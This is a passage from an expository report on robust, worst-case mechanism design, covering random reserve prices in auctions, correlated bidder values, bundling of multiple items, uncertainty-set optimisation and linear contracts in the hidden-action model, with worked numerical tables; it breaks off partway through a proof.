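$$Q(r) = \frac{1 - L/C}{\ln(C/L)} \cdot \frac{r}{r-L}\,\ln\frac{r}{L} \qquad \text{for } L < r \le C$$

and setting no reserve with probability (1 − *L*/*C*)/ln(*C*/*L*). In the example, the seller sets no reserve 48% of the time and otherwise draws one between 0.187 and 1. The next table compares this auction with one that never has a reserve.

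| Each bidder's value | No reserve | Random reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability | 0.250 | 0.382 |
| Equal-revenue distribution | 0.339 | 0.339 |

The reserve helps most when a strong bidder faces a weak one, and it loses sales when both bidders have middling values. Expected revenue varies between markets, whereas the best single-buyer lottery earned the same amount across a range of them. Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen attribute the difference to revenue being linear in the seller's probabilities but quadratic in nature's distribution, because two bidders draw from it. Many reserves therefore earn the seller the same expected revenue against nature's chosen distribution, but that revenue can change if nature chooses a different one.

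Independence also rules out the linear programmes used for one buyer. If one of two markets with independent bidders were drawn at random, each bidder's value would carry information about which market was drawn, and so about the other's value. The bidders would no longer be independent, so the set of allowed distributions is not convex. Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen solved the problem on a finite grid of values, made the grid finer to guess the general solution, and then checked that the guess was a saddle point.

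For three or more bidders, they found the best random reserve but not the best auction. Other mechanisms can earn more against the distribution that is worst for the random reserve, so the reserve and that distribution are no longer a saddle point of the full game. The random reserve also loses most of its value. With three bidders, a mean of 1/2 and a cap of 1, the formulas set no reserve about 98% of the time, and the guarantee rises only from 0.4375 to 0.4386, so a seller with three independent bidders might as well skip the reserve.

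### When the values may be correlated

These guarantees depend heavily on the bidders' values being independent. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two bidders values the item at 1, while the other values it at 0. Each bidder's value has a mean of 1/2, but the second-highest value is always 0, so a second-price auction without a reserve earns nothing. The seller could do better by ignoring one bidder and offering the other the single-buyer lottery, which guarantees expected revenue of 0.187.

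With more bidders, competition guarantees something even under the worst correlation. The highest value is at most *C*, and each of the other *n* − 1 values is at most the second-highest, written *v*₍₂₎. The sum of all the values is therefore at most *C* + (*n* − 1)*v*₍₂₎. Rearranging this and taking averages gives

$$\mathbb{E}[v_{(2)}] \;\ge\; \frac{n\mu - C}{n-1} = \mu - \frac{C-\mu}{n-1}$$

This is another lower bound built from known moments, and it is linear in the bidders' values. If the bound is not negative, it is reached when one randomly chosen bidder has a value of *C* and all the others have the same lower value. Suzdaltsev reports that no fixed reserve guarantees more than this bound once there are enough bidders. For a mean of 1/2 and a cap of 1, the second-price auction without a reserve guarantees the following amounts.

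| Bidders | Independent values | Any correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.485 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.497 | 0.444 |

Ethan Che studied random reserves for this problem in *Robustly Optimal Auction Design under Mean Constraints* (2022). According to *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (Bachrach, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Che found that a second-price auction with a random reserve is max-min optimal within a restricted class that Che calls competitive mechanisms. Suzdaltsev writes that Che's reserve approaches the seller's own value as the number of bidders grows.

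Bidders' values can be correlated because, for example, a licence is worth more to all of them in a growing economy. This kind of correlation is fairly harmless to the seller, since a strong bidder's rivals tend to value the item highly too. In the worst case, one bidder values the item highly exactly when the others do not. A seller who can rule that out should not plan for the right-hand column of the table.

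### What past auctions reveal

A seller who has run second-price auctions without a reserve can use the average price paid to estimate the expected second-highest value, and the average top bid to estimate the expected highest value. Bachrach and colleagues found the best mechanism for a seller who knows one or both of these expectations and an upper limit on bidders' values, which they set at 1.

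If the seller knows that the expected second-highest value is *η*, the second-price auction without a reserve earns exactly *η* under every distribution of values consistent with that knowledge. As with the employer's commission, the payoff depends only on what the designer knows. No mechanism can guarantee more, because there is a distribution consistent with *η* under which even a seller who knows the distribution can earn at most *η*. In this case, the *n* bidders have independent values from an equal-revenue distribution whose lowest value is 1 − (1 − *η*)^(1/*n*). Adding any reserve to the second-price auction, fixed or random, strictly lowers the guarantee.

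The expected highest value is less useful, because it gives little information about competition. With two independent bidders and an expected highest value of 1/2, the auction without a reserve guarantees revenue of only 0.086. In the worst case, each value is 1 with probability 0.29 and 0 otherwise, so a bidder with value 1 usually faces a rival with value 0. The best random reserve raises the guarantee to 0.2095.

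When the seller knows the expected highest and second-highest values, the choice of reserve price depends on how large the second is relative to the first. For example, with two bidders and an expected highest value of 1/2, the expected second-highest value must lie between 0.086 and 0.5. The seller should set no reserve if it is above 0.2095 and a random reserve if it is below.

Bachrach and colleagues proved that these auctions have the best guarantee among all mechanisms, truthful or not, that let each bidder take part without risking a loss. This holds for any number of bidders when their values are independent and identically distributed. The earlier result, for when the mean of each bidder's value is known, covered only two bidders.

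They also solved the problem for either average on its own when bidders' values can be correlated in any way. The guarantee based on the expected second-highest value does not change. With an expected highest value of 1/2, the guarantee falls from 0.2095 to 0.187, the same as for a single buyer whose value has a mean of 1/2, because in the worst case all but one bidder has a value of zero. A seller who does not know the correlation also cannot guarantee any benefit here from the kind of scheme studied by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, who argued that a seller who does know it can usually extract the entire surplus.

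Knowing the full distribution of prices can give a seller reason to set a reserve price, even though knowing only the average price does not. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information*, assume that the seller knows the full distribution of one ranked value, such as the highest or second-highest, and that bidders' values are independent but may have different distributions. Such data are common because many auction platforms disclose the final price but hide who bid what.

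Suppose two bidders have taken part in many past auctions, and the prices are distributed like the lower of two independent values, each uniform between 0 and 1. The average price is 1/3. A seller who knew only that average and the cap of 1 could guarantee expected revenue of 1/3 by setting no reserve. If the seller knows the whole distribution of prices, they can work out each bidder's value distribution on the assumption that both bidders have the same one. That distribution is uniform, so Myerson's reserve is 1/2. Using this reserve guarantees expected revenue of 5/12, about 0.417, even if the bidders' distributions differ.

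Tang and Wang proved that, with more than two bidders and a known distribution of the second-highest value, this recipe is max-min optimal if the implied common distribution is regular above the reserve. Without that condition, a suitable reserve still secures at least 2 − √2, or about 59%, of the best possible guarantee. If the seller instead knows the distribution of the highest value, a posted price is max-min optimal, because in the worst case only one bidder wants the item and an auction cannot guarantee more than a price can. A second-price auction with that price as its reserve would still be the better choice, since it has the same guarantee and earns more whenever at least two bidders value the item above the reserve.

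### When nature chooses what the bidders know

In all these auctions, bidders know what the item is worth to them. Bidders for an oil field or a broadcasting licence may not, and it may be worth about the same to all of them. The seller must then consider what the bidders have learned about the value as well as how it is distributed. Suzdaltsev notes that Brooks and Du found an optimal mechanism for items with such a *common value*. Their model fixes the distribution of that value and lets nature choose the bidders' information.

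The second-price auction works well with private values, but here it does not guarantee the seller any revenue. One bidder can bid the highest possible value while all the others bid zero. The winner then pays nothing, and no rival can profitably outbid them. The first-price auction does better because the winner pays their own bid, so winning with a high bid means paying a high price.

In *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, Zhang (2024) calculated the lowest revenue a first-price auction can produce across all the information bidders might have. The bidders may be learning algorithms, so Zhang requires only that no bidder could have earned more on average by making the same bid every time. This condition is weaker than full rationality, so it allows more outcomes in which revenue is low.

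In one of Zhang's examples, the item is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two bidders know its value. Both bid 0 when it is worth 0 and 1/3 when it is worth 1, and a random draw breaks the tie. The seller and each bidder earn 1/6 on average. A bidder who always bid slightly more than 1/3 would win every time but pay for worthless items, and so earn slightly less than 1/6. No other fixed bid does better, so the pattern can persist, although a bidder could gain by raising the bid only when the item is worth 1. Revenue can be even lower if the bidders sometimes bid 0 when the item is worth 1.

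Zhang then considered a seller who knows only the mean of the common value and a cap on it. Spreading out the distribution while keeping its mean fixed never raises the first-price guarantee, so the worst distribution is the most spread-out one, where the item is worth either nothing or the full cap. The guarantee is still positive, grows with the number of bidders, and is the highest of any standard auction format under Zhang's condition on bidding. A seller who knows only a mean and a cap therefore has to judge whether the bidders' values are private or common before choosing a format, and can't tell from those two numbers.

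## Selling several items, and robust optimisation without probabilities

If a seller has one item and one buyer, and knows the distribution of the buyer's value, the seller only has to find the best price. No rule this simple exists for two items. Suppose the buyer values each item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, the two values are independent, and an indifferent buyer buys. Selling the items separately earns 2 on average, whether the seller charges 1 or 2 for each. Selling them only as a pair for 3 earns 2.25 on average, because the buyer accepts with probability 3/4. If the possible values are 0 and 1 instead, selling the items separately for 1 each earns 1 on average, and no price for the pair earns more than 0.75.

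These examples and the rest of this section assume that a buyer's value for a set of items is the sum of the items' values. *Robustly Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (Che and Zhong, 2021) points out that even then, the best mechanism may be a menu of lotteries over the items, with a form that is highly sensitive to the distribution. Separate prices or a single bundle price can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of what that menu earns. Worst-case design is simpler because a seller who knows only a few moments cannot tell which elaborate menu would suit the market. The best guarantee often comes from a few price lotteries of the kind used for one item.

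### Separate lotteries or one bundle

Giannakopoulos and colleagues assume that the seller knows each item's mean *μ*ⱼ and an upper limit *σ*ⱼ on its standard deviation, but not how the values are related. The seller can offer each item through its own single-item lottery. Write *ρ*(*r*) for the bound on that lottery's approximation ratio when the coefficient of variation is *r*. Item *j* then earns at least *μ*ⱼ/*ρ*(*r*ⱼ), and an informed seller earns at most the sum of the means, so the ratio for all the items together is at most

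$$\frac{\sum_j \mu_j}{\sum_j \mu_j/\rho(r_j)} \;\le\; \rho(r_{\max})$$

where *r*ₘₐₓ is the largest coefficient of variation among the items. Correlation makes no difference to this bound, because the expected revenue from each item depends only on the distribution of that item's value. Nor does the bound get worse as the number of items grows.

If the values are independent, the seller can do better by selling everything as one bundle, because high values for some items tend to offset low values for others. The variance of the total is the sum of the variances, so for *m* items with the same mean and the same *r*, the total has a coefficient of variation of *r*/√*m*. A lottery over bundle prices therefore has a ratio of at most *ρ*(*r*/√*m*). The table shows the results when every item has a mean and standard deviation of 100.

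| Items | Coefficient of variation of the total | Bound on the bundle's ratio | Guarantee per item, bundle | Guarantee per item, separate lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.60 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.44 | 41.0 | 27.8 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1.79 | 56.0 | 27.8 |

The bound approaches 1 slowly. With 100 items it is still 1.37, and halving the excess over 1 from there takes roughly six times as many items. The bound is probably pessimistic, because it uses only the mean and variance of the total and not the fact that the total is a sum of independent parts.

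Bundling may help much less when items differ in importance. For any list of coefficients of variation, Giannakopoulos and colleagues constructed independent items for which no mechanism has a ratio noticeably below 1 + ln(1 + *r*ₘₐₓ²). In their construction, the most dispersed item accounts for nearly all of the buyer's value, so adding the other items barely reduces the relative variation of the total.

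The bundle is also risky if the seller wrongly assumes the values are independent. Suppose a common factor determines all sixteen values in the table, so that 84% of buyers value every item at 56 and the rest value every item at 327. Each item still has a mean and standard deviation of 100. The bundle lottery designed for independent values earns 12.2 per item, while separate lotteries still earn at least 27.8.

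### Which knowledge favours which format

Carroll proved in 2017 that selling each item separately is max-min optimal for a seller who knows the exact distribution of each item's value but nothing about how the values are related. Che and Zhong studied the case where the seller knows only moments, some of which can describe groups of items instead of single ones.

In Che and Zhong's model, the seller has divided the items into groups and knows the mean value of each item and a measure of the spread of each group's total value, such as the variance. They proved that the seller should sell each group as a bundle, with its own random price. This means selling every item separately if each is its own group, and selling one grand bundle if all the items form a single group. Other groupings give partial bundling. For example, a software firm that knows the spread of what customers would pay for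 all its office programs together, and for all its games together, should sell one office bundle and one games bundle.

When the measure of spread is the variance, the random price for group *K* follows the single-item lottery, with the group's total value in place of the item's value. Write *α* and *β* for the lowest and highest prices in that lottery. The lottery guarantees *α*, so the whole mechanism guarantees the sum of the *α*'s. To show that no mechanism can guarantee more, Che and Zhong constructed a distribution in which one random number *X* determines every value. The probability that *X* exceeds *x* is 1/*x* for *x* of at least 1, and the value of item *i* in group *K* is

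$$v_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_K}\,\min\{\alpha_K X,\ \beta_K\}$$

where *μ*_K is the sum of the means in the group. A finer menu normally earns more by separating buyers who care mostly about one item from buyers who care mostly about another. Here all the values rise together, and the items within a group always keep the same proportions, so there is nothing for such a menu to exploit. The virtual value of each item is also zero until its group's total reaches the cap *β*, as in the equal-revenue distribution for one item. The seller therefore gains nothing by changing which buyers below the cap get which items, and buyers at the cap already get the whole group for certain under the lottery.

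Several formats do equally well against this distribution, including a single price for everything, but their guarantees differ when each faces its own worst-case distribution. Take two items with means of 100 and standard deviations of 50 and 100. If the seller does not know how the values are related, separate lotteries guarantee expected revenue of 41.0 + 27.8 = 68.8, while the best lottery for the pair guarantees only 65.6. The lottery for the pair does worst when the two values are perfectly positively correlated, because their total then has its largest possible spread. If the two items had the same coefficient of variation, selling them as a pair would guarantee exactly as much as selling them separately.

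Splitting up a group can cost the seller more. Suppose the seller knows that every buyer's total value for two items is 100, and that each item is worth 50 on average. A price just under 100 for the pair earns almost 100 per buyer. But half of the buyers may value each item at 50, a quarter may value the first at 100 and the second at 0, and the other quarter the reverse. The best price for each item sold separately is then 50. Three-quarters of buyers pay it, which earns 37.5 per item, so selling the two separately earns at most 75.

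Economists have known since a 1976 paper by William Adams and Janet Yellen that bundling works well when buyers who like one item tend not to like the other. Che and Zhong's worst-case distribution has no such buyers, because all values rise together. But if the seller unbundled, the distribution that minimised revenue would include them, and the seller bundles to guard against that possibility.

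The result still holds if the seller learns something that is already true of the worst-case distribution. For instance, a seller who learns that the values have a mild positive correlation should not change the mechanism. Learning that the values are independent is different because it rules out a distribution in which all the values move together, which is why a bundle could beat separate lotteries in the table above.

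Che and Zhong also extended the argument to buyers who may know more or less about their own values. In their example, an investment bank knows how returns are distributed within each sector but not how the sectors are related or what its clients have learned. Under some conditions on the returns within a sector, the bank should sell one index product per sector.

One difficulty in applying the theorem is that a seller's knowledge depends partly on how it has sold before. A firm that has always sold bundles will have data on total values, while one that has always sold items separately will have data on the value of each item. A firm that applies the theorem will therefore tend to find that its current format is best, and it cannot use the theorem to work out whether collecting the other kind of data would be profitable.

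### Beliefs as a set of values

Operations researchers often describe uncertainty with an *uncertainty set*, the set of values they consider possible, instead of a probability distribution, and plan for the worst point in it. In *Optimal Design for Multi-Item Auctions*, Bandi and Bertsimas (2014) used this approach to design auctions that sell several items to several bidders with limited budgets, a problem that was largely unsolved in the usual probabilistic model. Bandi (2013) describes the method in detail in *Tractable Stochastic Analysis in High Dimensions via Robust Optimization*.

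The seller starts by estimating the mean and standard deviation of bidders' values for each item from past data. By the central limit theorem, the sum of *n* independent values is usually within a few multiples of *σ*√*n* of *nμ*. The seller therefore assumes that the values *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ for an item satisfy

$$\left|\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i - n\mu\,\right| \;\le\; \Gamma\,\sigma\sqrt{n}$$

where *Γ* is a small number such as 2 or 3. With four bidders for a licence, a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 30 and *Γ* = 2, the four values must add up to between 280 and 520. This allows values of 70 for everyone, but also 280 for one bidder and 0 for the other three.

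The seller next chooses an allocation and payments for every list of values in the set, so as to maximise the lowest total payment. Several conditions must hold at every point:

- The seller allocates no more of an item than there is.
- No bidder pays more than their budget.
- No bidder pays more than their allocation is worth to them.
- No bidder gains by reporting different values that also fit the set.

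The last two conditions are participation and truthfulness. A designer who uses probabilities also usually imposes them for every possible value, so they fit an approach that requires every condition to hold at every point. All the conditions are linear in the allocations and payments, but each point in the set has its own copy of them.

Bandi solves this problem in two stages. Before the auction, the seller finds the worst list of values in the set and the best allocation for those values, given the budgets. The solution yields *shadow prices*, which measure how much more the seller could earn at those values if an item were slightly more plentiful or a budget slightly larger. The seller uses these shadow prices to compute a reserve price for each combination of bidder and item.

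Once the bids arrive, the seller cancels the sale if they fall outside the set. Otherwise, each bidder receives the share computed in the first stage, and the seller allocates the rest to maximise the total amount by which bids exceed reserves, within the budgets. Each bidder's payment is based on the reserves for what they get, plus the loss their presence causes the other bidders. The second-price auction uses the same principle, since the winner's presence deprives the second-highest bidder of the item. At the worst point, nothing further is allocated and revenue equals the guarantee. Bandi uses linear programming duality to prove that no other mechanism guarantees more.

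The rule for cancelling sales can reward a bidder for underbidding. Suppose four bidders value a single licence at 200, 150, 100 and 100. Honest bids would total 550, and the sale would be cancelled. If the first bidder reported 160 instead, the total would be 510, and that bidder would win and pay 150 for a licence worth 200 to them. Truthfulness therefore holds only when the true values lie in the set. Bandi also assumes that the seller can divide items among bidders. If items are indivisible, the seller assigns each one at random, using the computed shares as probabilities, and the budget limits then hold only on average.

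With a single item and no budget limits, the mechanism becomes a second-price auction without the cancellation rule, and its reserve and guaranteed revenue are both

$$\mu - \frac{\Gamma\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The highest value is at least the average, which is at least this amount everywhere in the set. If all the values equal this amount, no seller can earn more. For the four licence bidders, the amount is 70. Budgets can lower the guarantee. If the seller has three such licences and each bidder has a budget of 40, the formula gives the smaller of 3 × 70 and 4 × 40, which is 160.

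The reserve depends heavily on the choice of set. If a shared factor such as the economy moves all the values, the seller can add a range for that factor, and the reserve then falls by the factor's largest possible drop, however many bidders there are. Bandi also proposes a set for normally distributed values that restricts only the sum of their squared distances from the mean, and derives from it a reserve of about *μ* + *σ*, or 130 for the licence. This reserve cannot be right, because the set also contains the case where every bidder's value is 70, and the licence would then go unsold.

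### The reported comparisons

Finding the worst point is NP-hard in general. Bandi used an algorithm that alternates between two linear programmes, and reported running times for up to 100 bidders and 50 items. The largest case took 45 minutes with uncorrelated values and 72.5 minutes with a correlation of 0.4. These times are slow for selling advertisements but fast enough for a spectrum auction.

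Bandi also compared the single-item version with Myerson's auction when the seller assumes the wrong distribution. Both sellers assumed a normal distribution with mean 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2, but the simulated bidders drew their values from a different distribution. The table gives the revenue of Bandi's auction relative to Myerson's.

| What the sellers got wrong | Difference in revenue |
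|---|---|
| Shape (gamma, beta, triangular or uniform) | +27% to +104% |
| Standard deviation (true one between a quarter and five times the assumed one) | +3% to +54% |
| Mean (true one a quarter of the assumed one) | +18% to +34% |
| Mean (true one twice the assumed one) | −18% to −39% |
| Mean (true one three times the assumed one) | −31% to −58% |

Myerson's auction also did better when the true distribution was close to the assumed one.

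The gains in the first row are implausibly large. The two auctions differ only in their reserves. For a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, Myerson's condition gives a reserve of about 1.13, but Bandi lists 1.76. A gamma distribution with this mean and standard deviation is an exponential distribution, for which the ideal reserve is 1. With one bidder, a reserve of 1 earns 0.8% more than a reserve of 1.13 and 22% more than one of 1.76. Additional bidders narrow both gaps, yet the reported gain in this case is 70%. A reserve near the mean is still plausibly a safe choice for a seller who doesn't know the shape of the distribution, but these simulations are weak evidence of how much it is worth.

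### A worst point or a worst distribution

The two approaches can lead to opposite recommendations for the same mean and variance. In Suzdaltsev's model, where bidders' values are independent, a seller who has no use for the item should not set a fixed reserve price. With Bandi and Bertsimas's set, the same seller needs one, because the set allows one bidder to value the item at 280 and the others at 0, and without a reserve the winner would then pay nothing. Independence makes such a combination very unlikely, but their method treats every point in the set alike.

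| Licence bidders | Set with *Γ* = 2 | Set with *Γ* = 3 | Mean and variance, independent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 | 36.4 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 65.4 | 48.0 | 91.9 |
| 4 | 70.0 | 55.0 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 73.2 | 59.8 | 95.9 |

All three columns approach 100 as the number of bidders grows. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for the sets and 1/*n* for the known moments.

The set is more cautious here because its guarantee holds in every auction whose values fit it, while a guarantee based on moments is an average over many auctions. But the set's guarantee may not hold when values fall outside it, so it can also be too optimistic. With one bidder and *Γ* = 2, the reserve and the guarantee are both 40. By Cantelli's inequality, up to a fifth of buyers could have values just below 40, so a price of 40 guarantees average revenue of only 32. The central limit theorem does not help with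 one bidder, and it may be a poor approximation with four.

Robust optimisation without probabilities gives the same guarantee as optimising against the worst distribution when the seller knows only which values are possible. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution over those values, including one that puts all its weight on the worst point, and no distribution can give a lower average than the payoff at that point. Knowing a moment as well usually rules out that distribution and raises the guarantee.

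Regret minimisation also combines selling several items with robust optimisation without probabilities. If the seller knows only upper limits on the values, every value could be 0, so no mechanism guarantees any revenue. *Regret Minimization and Separation in Multi-Bidder, Multi-Item Auctions* studies this case and proves that selling each item in its own second-price auction with a random reserve gives the smallest worst-case regret. Nature's best strategy is to randomise over points in the set of possible values, which amounts to choosing a distribution. Under this distribution, each bidder's values for the different items again rise together.

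The main practical advantage of uncertainty sets is that they make computation easier. The worst distribution is hard to compute when there are several unknown values, but a set defined by linear inequalities often leads to problems that standard software can solve. Uncertainty sets may also suit a government that will auction a band of spectrum only once, since it may care more about the revenue in that auction than about an average. They are less useful to a platform that runs thousands of auctions a day, which has little reason to give up average revenue for protection in each one.

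## Linear contracts when only expected rewards are known

The sellers in the previous sections did not know what an item was worth to a buyer. An employer can see a worker's monthly sales but not the effort behind them. Economists study this problem with the *hidden-action model*, in which a *principal* (here the employer) pays an *agent* (the worker) for results.

### The hidden-action model

The worker chooses one of several actions. Action *i* costs the worker *c*ᵢ and brings the employer a random reward *x* from a distribution *F*ᵢ with mean *R*ᵢ. The employer sees only the reward, so a contract specifies a payment *t*(*x*) for each possible reward. The expected payment under action *i* is *T*ᵢ. Both sides care only about averages, so the worker picks the action with the highest *T*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ, and the employer keeps *R*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ on average.

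*Simple vs. Optimal Contracts*, a conference talk by Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2019), gives the example of a website owner who hires someone to attract visitors. The table shows how likely each reward is.

| Effort | Cost | No visitor (0) | General visitor (3) | Targeted visitor (7) | Both (10) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 72% | 18% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Medium | 1 | 12% | 48% | 8% | 32% | 5.2 |
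| High | 2 | 0% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 7.2 |

Suppose the contract pays 0, 1, 2 and 5 for the four rewards. The expected payments are 0.44 for low effort, 2.24 for medium and 3.40 for high. After costs, the worker keeps 0.44, 1.24 or 1.40, and so chooses high effort. The owner keeps 7.2 − 3.4 = 3.8.

The employer's payments to the worker cannot be negative, a condition called *limited liability*. Without it, the employer could sell the job to the worker for a fee just below the largest surplus that any action creates. The worker would then keep every reward and choose the most efficient action, and the employer would receive almost the whole surplus through the fee. The model excludes this solution because few workers could afford the fee.

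The model also includes an action that costs the worker nothing, so the worker never has a reason to refuse a contract. When two actions are equally good for the worker, the worker takes the one the employer prefers. The usual defence is that a slightly higher payment would make the worker prefer that action anyway.

### How odd the best contract can look

An employer who knows every distribution can find the best contract by linear programming. For each action, the employer solves for the cheapest payments that make the worker prefer it, then compares the results. The website owner's best contract pays 3.57 when both visitors arrive and nothing otherwise. This still secures high effort, and the owner keeps 5.06.

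That contract is at least easy to explain. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, by Dütting and colleagues, gives an example with six rewards and four actions where the best contract is much stranger.

| Action | Cost | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
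| D | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| **Best payment** | | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 |

The worker receives 3.93 for a reward of 5 and nothing for a reward of 5.2, so a salesperson on this contract would cancel an order to bring the total down. The contract pays nothing for 5.2 because only action D can produce that reward, and paying for it would encourage D when the employer wants C. The employer gets C for an expected payment of 2.04, barely above the worker's cost of taking that action, and keeps 2.95. If payments had to rise with the reward, or if only two of them could be positive, the employer would have to pay more than 2.04 in expectation to get C.

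The contract also depends on the exact probabilities. Suppose each action's mean stays the same, but A now yields either 1 or 5, while B, C and D yield either 1 or 5.2. Then only A ever earns the worker anything, so the worker chooses it and collects 0.99 on average for no effort, while the employer keeps 1.02. The employer would have kept 2.01 by paying nothing.

### The theorem

Dütting and colleagues studied an employer who knows the cost and expected reward of every action and the list of possible rewards, but nothing else about the reward distributions. If zero is a possible reward, some linear contract, *t*(*x*) = *αx*, has the highest guarantee among all contracts with non-negative payments.

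Nature picks a reward distribution for each action, which can be any distribution over the listed rewards with the known mean. This choice matters only if there are at least three possible rewards, because with two the mean determines the distribution.

The worker, unlike the employer, knows the true distributions and responds to them. This assumption matters because a worker who didn't know them would choose based on some attitude to uncertainty, which the employer would have to know. There can be any number of actions, with any relation between their costs and rewards, and some actions may be wasteful.

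Zero has to be a possible reward because the employer would otherwise pay a share of the lowest reward, which is certain. If the lowest possible reward is *x*₁, the best contract pays a share of the excess, *α*(*x* − *x*₁). In the example with six rewards, an employer who knows only the means should pay 67% of everything above 1, which guarantees 2.31. The best plain commission in that example is 0%, which guarantees 2.01. Dütting and colleagues add that an employer may also be unsure of the rewards, and may want a contract that allows for even a slim chance of getting nothing.

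### Finding the best share

A worker on a share *α* expects *αR*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ from action *i*. As *α* rises, the worker switches to actions with higher expected rewards. Between two switching points, a higher share only costs the employer money, so the best share is either zero or a switching point. The worker is indifferent between actions *i* and *k* when

$$\alpha = \frac{c_i - c_k}{R_i - R_k}$$

For the salesperson at the start of the report, who could bring in 10,000 a month by coasting or 30,000 by working hard at a cost of 8,000, this gives a share of 8,000/20,000, or 40%. The employer then keeps 18,000 a month, compared with 15,000 under the half share in that example. The website owner, knowing only the three means, should pay about 26%. The worker then chooses medium effort, and the owner keeps 3.87 on average, whatever the distributions.

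Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 5 and 10. The worker can choose an action with mean reward 2 at no cost, one with mean reward 6 at cost 1, or one with mean reward 8 at cost 2.5.

| Share | Worker's action | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Free | 2 |
| 1/4 | Middling | 4.5 |
| 3/4 | Demanding | 2 |

The best share is 1/4. It pays 1.25 for a reward of 5 and 2.5 for a reward of 10, and it guarantees 4.5.

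Now suppose the employer pays the 2.5 only for a reward of 10 and nothing for 5. This looks like a cheaper version of the same contract. Nature can respond with these distributions, which have the right means:

| Action | 0 | 5 | 10 | Expected bonus | Bonus less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free (mean 2) | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middling (mean 6) | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Demanding (mean 8) | 0% | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | −1.0 |

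The middling action now earns the bonus no more often than the free one, because most of its reward comes from outcomes worth 5. The worker therefore takes the free action, and the employer keeps 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 it would keep by paying nothing.

One can find the guarantee of any contract by plotting its payments against the rewards and stretching one string over the top of the points and another underneath. An action with mean reward *R* can have any expected payment between the two strings at *R*, depending on its reward distribution. To check whether the worker might choose a given action, one assigns it its highest expected payment and all the others their lowest. Under the bonus, the expected payment can be between 0 and 0.5 for the free action and between 0.5 and 1.5 for the middling one, so the worker may choose the free action. For a linear contract, both strings are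 the same straight line, so the mean reward alone determines the expected payment.

The next table applies this to several contracts. In the "all or nothing" column, every action yields 0 or 10. The "bonus" column uses the distributions above. In the "small sales" column, the free action yields 0 or 5 and the other two yield 0 or 10.

| Payments for 0, 5 and 10 | All or nothing | Bonus | Small sales | Guarantee |
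|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.25, 2.5 (share of 1/4) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0, 0, 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 0, 2.5, 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0, 0, 5/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5.0 | 1.67 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The 2019 talk illustrates the theorem with a similar grid, in which a linear contract's row has the same number in every column. The fourth row shows that the linear contract is not the best choice in every column. An employer who knew that the free action yields only 0 or 5, and that the other two actions yield only 0 or 10, could pay the smaller bonus and keep 5.

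### A little more than the best share

At a share of exactly 1/4, the worker is indifferent between the free action and the middling one. The guarantee of 4.5 relies on the worker choosing the middling action. If the worker chooses the free one, the employer keeps 1.5. A share of 26% makes the worker strictly prefer the middling action to the free one and costs the employer only 0.06.

Errors in the means have the same effect. If the middling action yields 5.5 on average instead of 6, a share of 25% is no longer enough to make the worker choose it, and the employer again keeps 1.5. A share of 30% would have left the employer 3.85, or 4.2 if the mean is 6 after all. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, describe raising the share as a "safe" direction, because paying slightly more than the best share loses only slightly more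 money, while paying slightly less can lose the worker's effort.

Small departures from a linear contract need a margin too. Rounding the payment for 5 down from 1.25 to 1.20 lowers the guarantee from 4.5 to 1.5, because under some distributions with the same expected rewards, the missing 0.05 is enough to make the worker choose the free action. A contract that pays 1.3 for 5 and 2.7 for 10 isn't linear either, but it guarantees 4.38. An employer who wants round numbers should therefore pay slightly more than the linear contract does.

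### The original proof

Dütting and colleagues take an arbitrary contract *t* and draw a straight line through its payments at reward zero and at the highest possible reward, *X*. The line is an affine contract with constant *t*(0) and slope (*t*(*X*) − *t*(0))/*X*. They then look for distributions under which *t* does no better than this contract.

Suppose first that the contract pays more for a reward of zero than for *X*. Nature makes every action yield only 0 or *X*, so actions with higher mean rewards pay the worker less on average. The action the worker chooses costs at least as much as the free one, so it must pay at least as much, and its mean reward is therefore no higher. The employer could guarantee the free action's mean reward by paying nothing, which is a linear contract with a share of zero.

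Otherwise the line is flat or rises. If every payment lies on it, *t* is already affine. If not, the payment for some reward in between lies off the line. Let *i*\* be the action the worker would choose under the affine contract.

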